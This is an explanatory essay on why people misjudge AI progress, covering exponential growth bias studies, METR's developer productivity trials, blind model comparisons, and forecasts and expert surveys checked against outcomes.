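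The results of these two studies don't necessarily conflict with how little other participants knew about poker programs. Science fiction alone could lead people to expect a great deal of machines by 2040, even if they don't know what machines can do now.

In a smaller comparison in the dissertation, Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, had told him 2025 or 2030, and had called himself more pessimistic than most experts. When 2025 ended, people were still driving the great majority of those miles. The public's forecast may prove more accurate than Russell's, although it initially seemed to show a failure to appreciate exponential progress.

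### Motivated reasoning about humans and chimpanzees

Meikle's other explanation is that people resist conclusions they dislike. In one of his studies, 802 people compared the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees. They chose which was more intelligent, and whether the difference was a factor of a hundred, a thousand or a million. Then they chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%.

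Meikle worked out what their own answers implied for 50 years later and asked whether they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, suppose someone said that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year. Since 1.5^50 is about 640 million, computers would end up roughly 640,000 times more intelligent than humans. (Meikle rounded this to 600,000.)

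People agreed slightly less when the comparison was with humans (average rating 4.29) than with chimpanzees (4.54, *p* = .024). This effect is very small, at about 0.16 standard deviations, and explains about 1% of the variation in ratings. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. That effect is modest, at about 0.36 standard deviations, and explains about 3% of the variation.

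"Reject" is a strong word for this result. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people in the human group were, on average, slightly closer to agreeing than to disagreeing. The two groups also weren't rating the same claims, because each person's statement depended on the starting point and growth rate they had chosen. Some may have doubted that any growth rate would last for 50 years. Others, as Meikle acknowledges, may not have thought that human and computer intelligence lie on a single scale.

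His next study, with 639 participants, kept the predictions the same and varied their stated consequences. Some participants read only that by 2060 machines will be able to do most of the tasks that people can do today. Others read the same prediction with a pleasant consequence, the freedom to pursue their passions, or an unpleasant one, mass unemployment. Averaged over four such statements, agreement was 4.16 for the plain version, 4.15 for the pleasant one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one, which was about 0.4 standard deviations below the others.

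This is better evidence of motivated reasoning, but it has an alternative explanation. A person who fully accepts that machines will be able to do most tasks can still doubt that mass unemployment will follow, and the only way to express that doubt is to disagree with the whole sentence. (The pleasant version also adds a claim, and that didn't lower agreement, so the extra length of the sentence can't be the whole reason.)

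The last study, with 909 people, tested whether the two biases reinforce each other. Participants read that machines would either help with a growing number of jobs or replace the people doing them, and that this number would grow at a slow, moderate or fast rate. They were again more willing to accept the pleasant outcome, by 0.34 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to accept the outcome when growth was fast than when it was slow. Meikle had predicted that faster growth would strengthen the dislike of unpleasant outcomes, but it didn't do so significantly.

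The effect of the growth rate is hard to interpret because the dates differed so much. Machines would take over essentially all jobs by the year 4516 with slow growth and by 2055 with fast growth, and people could doubt the 2055 date without being biased. That date also appears to be miscalculated. In the study, the number of jobs taken over started at 50,000 in 2018 and grew by 50% a year, so it would reach all 125 million American jobs by 2038.

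### The published paper and the penny

Meikle and Bonner published the work in 2024 as *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a six-page paper in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. The paper reports two experiments, according to the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, while the dissertation had six studies. One finding in the release, that people reject unpleasant implications even when they predicted the growth rate themselves, matches the study of humans and chimpanzees. The release's sample question asks people to imagine AI equal to humans in 20 years and say how positive they feel. That question is not in the dissertation, so the paper seems to include some new material. The release doesn't mention the comparison with experts, which had gone against the hypothesis.

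To illustrate growth bias, Meikle asks in the release whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. He says that the billion is the intuitive choice, but that the penny becomes "more than 184 billion dollars".

The real figure is a million times larger. Doubling a penny 64 times gives 2^64 (18,446,744,073,709,551,616) cents, or about 184 quadrillion dollars. *Intuition and exponential growth* retells an old legend that provides a check on this arithmetic. The inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Teichman and Zamir (2022), who write about growth bias and the law, give the total as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains, one fewer than the number of cents.

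After 44 doublings, a penny becomes about $176 billion, so the release's figure is about twenty doublings too low. Meikle or whoever wrote the release probably made a mistake with units rather than showing growth bias. But the error is an underestimate, as growth bias would produce, and nobody noticed it before publication. The error doesn't affect the choice, because the penny passes a billion dollars after 37 doublings.

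Meikle calls the example especially relevant to AI because AI has progressed exponentially. But language models have had far fewer than 64 doublings. METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is roughly eight doublings. A penny doubled eight times is $2.56. Someone who added a penny each time would expect nine cents, which is badly wrong but much less so than the same mistake over 64 doublings.

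### Why misjudging numbers may not mean misjudging AI

In all the classic experiments, researchers chose the quantity and supplied the numbers, and in the bank study they also gave participants the growth rate. People who use a chatbot are given none of these. They notice that it now writes a usable letter, or that it still invents references, and have to decide for themselves how much that matters. Whether they notice a change need not depend on how good they are at compound interest.

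Not knowing what AI can do is a different mistake from misjudging its growth. If the pond owner hasn't looked at the weed since day 10, he will be wrong about day 25, however well he can extrapolate. Meikle's list of tasks shows that people had missed recent developments, but he gave the list and the bank question to separate groups, so he could not show that growth bias was responsible. He would have needed to give both to the same people and find that those who guessed lowest on one also guessed lowest on the other.

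The bias also runs in only one direction, so it might explain why people were unprepared for ChatGPT, but it can't by itself explain why opinion has swung between excitement and disappointment within months. It also doesn't apply to every measure of progress. Someone who expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to keep rising by the same number of points would have been close to right.

Growth bias is most likely to matter when people make plans using a number that is growing exponentially. Suppose a manager sees that time horizons doubled in the past four months, from one hour to two, and expects them to grow by another hour every four months. She would predict a horizon of eight hours in two years, but if the doubling continued, it would be 128 hours. That mistake could ruin her plans. Meikle points out that people can avoid it by calculating instead of guessing, but the participants in his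 bank study weren't allowed to calculate.

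## What users can and cannot notice

People who use a language model every day may have trouble judging progress from their own experience, such as by noticing whether this year's model saves them more time than last year's. In controlled studies, users misjudge how much time AI saves, usually by guessing too high. They also often fail to prefer a newer model when nobody tells them which one they are using.

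### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, the programmers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

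The table applies the results to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' prediction | 46 min |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 48 min |
| Prediction by 34 economists | 37 min |
| Prediction by 54 machine learning experts | 37 min |
| Measured | 71 min |

AI made the programmers 19% slower, and they came away believing it had made them faster. (The confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

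The measured times came from the programmers' own records, which contradicted their impression. The programmers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take, as their predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they had no direct comparison, because nobody did the same task twice. The tasks also ranged from minutes to hours, which makes a difference of a fifth easy to miss.

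The developers may also have been judging effort more than speed. Some said work felt easier with AI. In screen recordings, the developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible.

Becker and colleagues think AI slowed these programmers down partly because the projects were large and the programmers already knew them well. This doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI tools from the summer of 2024 cut the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval.

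### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

METR calls these figures very weak evidence for how much AI's effect has grown, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. Some participants ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and then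 struggled to say how long a task had taken.

The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, and METR thinks the true time saving is larger, though nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data with deliberately generous assumptions about what is missing and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

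The refusals are evidence too, since people who turn down paid work to avoid giving up a tool must value it. But the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

Surveys produce much larger figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Asked how much more value they produced, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both kinds of answer can be honest. For example, AI lets a researcher build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the time, but she might not have bothered to build one without it.

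METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident both had overstated their gains. The lowest estimates came from METR's own staff, who were more familiar with the 2025 trial.

Users could be badly wrong about how much AI helps them and still roughly right about how much it has improved. If they overrate every model by the same factor, that factor cancels out when they compare one year with another. The survey's respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, an improvement of about 1.5 times. In METR's trials, AI at first added 19% to the time tasks took and later cut it by 18% for the returning programmers, an improvement of 1.45 times. These figures measure different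 things in different people, and the trials are imprecise enough that the match could be luck.

### A minute saved, or seven seconds

People make the same mistake with tasks that take only a minute or two. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,237 American adults and 24 tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or explaining how to boil an egg. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window.

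The first group expected AI to save 68 seconds per task, but overall it saved no significant amount of time. They predicted almost exactly how long they would take working alone, but tasks with AI took nearly a minute longer than they had predicted. They expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only about 17 seconds. Frequent AI users were no better at predicting than others.

AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On one logic problem, people expected it to save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by nearly two because GPT-4o tended to give long answers that were hard to follow. People also rated the tasks 0.6 points less mentally demanding with AI on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time, which would also fit what some of METR's programmers said.

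*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three more studies by the same group, with 2,691 participants in all. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving that could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made them ten seconds slower. People also used AI more than they expected to. One group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, while another group, free to choose, used it for 47%.

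People didn't correct the mistake after using AI. In the experiment, some people were assigned to do two tasks with AI and others to do two alone. Everyone then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The people who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

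These tasks all took less than five minutes, and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so the studies can't show how useful newer models are for longer work. But they suggest why a newer model might not feel better on short tasks. With AI, people spent about 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the reply, which was almost all of their time. Working without AI took 94 seconds. Even a model that answered instantly and perfectly would have saved them little unless it also made the prompt quicker to write or the reply quicker to read.

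### Why a better model can look the same

Everyday questions also leave little room for better answers. Suppose a model answers 95% of a user's questions correctly and its successor answers 98%. If she asks each model 50 questions, she should expect two or three mistakes from the old one and one from the new one. But there is about a 30% chance that the new model will make at least as many mistakes as the old one. She can also count only the mistakes she notices.

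The same improvement is much easier to see in long tasks. On the office worker's twenty-step task, it would raise the success rate from 36% to 67%, which could make a model useful for work that is slow to check.

Improvement has also been uneven. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a task many times and adjust it to favour the kind of attempt that succeeded. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, as it can with a program that has to pass tests or a maths problem with a known answer. A computer can't check advice about a difficult boss in the same way. Karpathy gives this as one reason models improved so much more at programming than at writing or advice. He also thinks AI companies assign more people to programming because businesses pay more for it.

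Finally, people can struggle to grade work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who knows no German can't tell which of two German translations is better. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) reports an experiment that may show this. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, either alone or with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results out of seven.

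Having a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. However, people with newer models did no better than people with older ones, even though the models' unaided work improved steadily with the computation used to train them. Merali concludes that people settle for a fixed standard and so limit what they get from a better model. They had good reason to aim higher, because a grade of five doubled their pay and the average was well below that. Some may not have been able to see how to improve the work, but the experiment can't distinguish them from people who didn't try.

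Newer models did make people faster, by about 8% for each year of progress. On a 25-minute task, that is two minutes a year. METR's programmers missed a 19% difference and even got its direction wrong, so it would be surprising if many people noticed 8%. (Merali's participants had only a chat window with few tools, which probably understates what newer models can do as agents.)

### Blind comparisons

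In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice when a model is changed without telling them, although they used face recognition and not language models. They had 252 people look for matches to historical photographs over eight rounds. In each round, the website randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model. In 49% of cases, people were right about whether the model had changed, about as good as guessing.

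Blind tests of chatbots usually ask which answer people prefer, and that is harder to interpret. An even split could mean that nobody sees a difference, or that everybody does and they disagree about which answer is better. A majority for the newer model gives a rough estimate of how often people can tell. Suppose that in a share *s* of comparisons the voter recognises the newer model's answer as better, and that in the rest the voter picks at random. The newer model's share of the vote is then

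*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2

so *s* = 2*p* − 1.

When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, OpenAI reported that testers preferred it to GPT-4o for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the comparison. If testers always chose GPT-4.5 when they could tell it was better, and otherwise chose at random, they could tell only about 14% to 26% of the time.

Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five humorous prompts and asked people to vote. GPT-4.5 got 56% of the vote on the first prompt but 43% and 35% on the next two, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025). It won only one of the five, although Karpathy preferred it every time and attributed the gap to taste, as TBPN Digest (2025) reports. Many voters evidently saw a difference and preferred the older model, since people who saw no difference wouldn't have voted almost two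 to one on the third prompt.

GPT-5 had a similar reception in August 2025, when some ChatGPT users complained that it was stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 evaluators compare the two models blind in 850 conversations on personal topics. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight if people had no preference, though Surge AI calls the preference clear. A public website also let people vote blind between the two models, and VentureBeat reported that the results users posted were split.

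Both tests used the version of GPT-5 that answers without long reasoning, and Surge AI deliberately left out science and difficult reasoning. The tests suggest that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at friendly conversation, but they don't show whether it was more capable.

The reasoning version did even worse with users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. GPT-5 came 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, although other benchmarks suggest the opposite order. It did little better on programming questions. Scale AI, which also sells human evaluations, then asked annotators to write prompts to compare the models. GPT-5 still lost most of its contests against 11 of 12 rivals. These votes may not have been blind, and OpenAI had designed this version mainly for programming and agents. But someone who judged GPT-5 by chatting with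 it could easily have concluded that more reasoning made it worse.

### Which models people use

Until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT users had to pick a model from a menu. A commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* says a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do, because they were stuck on GPT-4o and didn't know which of the confusingly named models were better. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing for them. Mowshowitz thought this only partly solved the problem.

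According to a February 2026 essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), 90% or more of users still don't pay. Free users may have less access to the strongest models, though the ones they use aren't necessarily old.

### Invisible progress or limited usefulness?

After reports that AI development was slowing down, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (January 2025) that most people miss progress because it happens where they don't look. He points out that in June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on a set of very hard science questions, while by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 was beating experts in the relevant fields. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Few people would notice either change, because few do graduate-level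 science or repair open-source software.

In Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely recalls writing in June 2024 that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4. He changed his mind mainly because of reasoning models. He also complains that most big news sites ignored OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024, and that several ran headlines about a slowdown around the same time.

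The blind comparisons support Lovely's view that ordinary chat is a poor guide to progress on hard problems. But the public couldn't see part of the progress he describes simply because OpenAI had announced o3 without releasing it. The benchmarks he cites may also exaggerate what users were missing, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing SWE-bench Verified solutions that METR later showed them.

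Axios' *The three realities of AI* quotes an April 2026 post in which Karpathy made a related argument about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their opinion of AI too much. They shared videos of its voice mode failing at simple questions, while programmers who paid for the best agents saw them reorganise an entire code base in an hour.

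Karpathy didn't think that paying for a subscription would be enough to change sceptics' minds. He said that the best models had improved most in technical work and much less in search, writing and advice. A sceptic who bought the most expensive subscription and asked for recipes might therefore correctly conclude that the models had improved little at that task. Not every critic underestimates AI. Axios also describes a group of "resisters" who understand the technology and want nothing to do with it.

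Evans had already rejected a similar explanation in February, when he responded to OpenAI's description of a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. He replied that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. He thinks talk of this gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI doesn't have clear "product-market fit", meaning a product that meets a strong demand.

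Karpathy and Evans could both be right about what models can do, but they differ over what people would do with better ones. Evans notes that OpenAI hopes advertising will pay for giving free users its most powerful models, so that they will use ChatGPT more. If free users do use it more, this will support Karpathy's view that many of them had been judging AI by weaker models. If they still can't think of anything to ask it, that will support Evans.

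Whether the evidence so far favours Evans or Karpathy depends on the kind of work. Merali found that better models didn't lead to better work, which favours Evans, at least for office tasks in a chat window. But Karpathy's view fits the experience of programmers in the winter of 2025–26, when many who had dismissed coding agents tried newer ones and changed how they worked. Someone who hasn't found a use for ChatGPT may be missing something, or may have a job in which it isn't much help.

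Heavy users can make the opposite mistake by assuming that the rest of the world resembles programming. Karpathy told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to agents, so he sees AI mostly at what it does best. Willison points to Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, whose publicly recorded code contributions rose markedly in the three months after November 2025. That is better evidence than an impression, but it covers only one person's programming. Contributions are also an imperfect measure, because an agent can produce a lot of code that isn't worth much.

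In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains. Practice may make AI more useful, people who benefit from it may use it more, or regular users may overrate it. Axios cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. This supports the first two explanations but doesn't rule out the third. Even experts with good tools can misjudge them. In METR's 2025 trial, a guess that AI made no difference would have been more accurate than the estimates of the programmers who used it.

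## Forecasts compared with what happened

A forecast with a date and a number can be checked against what happened, unlike a user's feeling that a model has barely improved. Since 2021, researchers have collected enough such forecasts about AI to see which way people err. Most forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise, while some famous predictions that machines would take over whole jobs gave dates that were much too early. There are exceptions in both directions, which rule out some of the simpler explanations.

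### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level.

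| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH "ended up being much faster than predicted". The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was bold. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability.

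The miss on MATH was partly bad luck. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the forecast's target date. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the target date had been one day earlier.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the result on MATH (69.6%) fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU at the 66th, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better than him. Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MMLU for the second year running.

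The accuracy of Steinhardt's MATH forecast depends on whether models may use tools. Soon after the deadline, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH when researchers let it run code. Steinhardt's question didn't allow calculators, so that score wouldn't have counted. Someone who thinks it should count would say that his forecast was soon far too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and experts in fields such as AI and climate. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

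| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of less than 10%, so it is hard to attribute all four misses to bad luck. The olympiad result alone doesn't prove that they were wrong to doubt it, since an event with a probability of 2.3% happens about one time in 43. The four misses are also not independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in mathematical reasoning would have been surprised by at least two of the outcomes.

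In the same tournament, participants were much too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

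### Experts overtaken within weeks

Three years later, experts were still underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately.

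This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on a section with only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, a model that could solve only 15% of such problems would get five or more right about 6% of the time. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low under the rules of the question, but it is much less certain that programming ability reached their 2030 level.

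The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. Panelists predicted the longest that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median and within 20 minutes of the experts'.

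People who follow AI for a living have also underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. By early March her forecast of the 50% horizon "already seemed clearly too conservative", she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher says that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's coding model of the time were both well above his expectations. He says he then raised his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded those too.

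Surprise is still an unreliable way to judge whether a forecast was wrong. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it, she found the case more ambiguous.

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were modestly ahead of AI at the time. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis suggested that AI had caught up, and on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence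 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute compares new models with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. A live contest avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports one in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, though the margin was so small that it could easily be chance. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. Cowen's forecast now looks much better than Silver's, though it is not yet clear that the machines are ahead.

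### Predictions that came too early

The most famous failed forecasts about AI are overestimates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do", but by 1985 they still weren't. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had made a much narrower prediction, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

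In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and by May 2025 the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since his prediction, the New York Times reported. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

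His defence has some merit, because besides reading images, radiologists talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the result. But his advice was about whether to train for the job, and someone who followed it in 2016 would have missed a decade of strong demand.

A more recent forecast, *AI 2027*, overestimated progress by much less. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published it with colleagues in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure that readers of the AI Futures Project's blog have debated since. If that ratio held, the story's superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 instead of March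 2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland overestimated a year's progress, but they didn't keep pushing their forecasts later. A few months afterward, Kokotajlo decided he had become too pessimistic, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so good that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The team's dates moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

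The Metaculus community, by contrast, moved its forecast later. In August 2025, its median date for the first "weakly general AI" was April 2027, about 20 months away. By July 2026, it was August 2028, about 25 months away. During those eleven months, time horizons grew quickly and the expert panel kept guessing too low.

The later date is probably due to how the question defines success. A single system has to pass a Turing test modelled on a defunct contest, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn to explore the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge in at most 100 hours of play. AI companies have little to gain from demonstrating that combination, so the later date may reflect doubt that anyone will try more than a loss of confidence in AI. The question is still open, so nobody can score the forecast as an overestimate yet.

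### How expert timelines move

Surveys of AI researchers record how expectations change, though they can't settle how fast AI will arrive. The research group AI Impacts has asked the same two questions since 2016. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is about full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which researchers saw an even chance of each. The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, 2026).

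| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years over the sixteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less over the same sixteen months. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a convincing fake song by a given artist. On average, the expected date moved one year earlier, and for 11 tasks it moved later. The change was smaller partly because a task expected in eight years can't move thirteen years earlier. But the difference also suggests that ChatGPT changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their opinion of what it could do next.

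The 2016 survey provides a rough check on researchers' short-term forecasts. For 15 of the 18 tasks it covered, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later expected dates than those surveyed in 2016. Researchers may have been too optimistic about specific tasks but, judged by their later forecasts, too pessimistic about overall progress. The survey method could also explain the later dates. Grace and colleagues kept every task on the list whether or not AI could already do it, and some researchers, like Meikle's laypeople, may have named future years for tasks AI could already do.

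The wording of a question in AI Impacts surveys can affect the answers more than the year of the survey. In 2023, respondents' forecast for when machines could do every occupation was about 70 years later than their forecast for every task. In December 2024, the gap was 56 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference. People may have given later dates for occupations because they first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

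Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the participants were given a probability, such as 50%, and named a year, while the other half were given a year and named a probability. In 2023, the first group expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. This 17-year difference between similar groups surveyed in the same month is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because every survey mixed the two versions, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

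Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. The December 2024 survey could also have been biased the other way, because AI Impacts invited people who had published at academic venues, where the leading companies publish less and less. Staff who see the newest models were therefore probably underrepresented. About 10% of the people contacted replied.

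The standing panel's headline date for AGI, its median expert forecast of 2050 in spring 2026, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely. Without the assumption, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving moves to around 2057. A 50% chance overall equals a 62.5% chance under the assumption, which is halfway between the experts' figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

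In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, and 22% said it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample was small, and the poll required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while the standing panel required it to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Within two years, researchers' answers to similar-sounding questions ranged from "already" to 2098, and much of that range comes from how the questions were worded.

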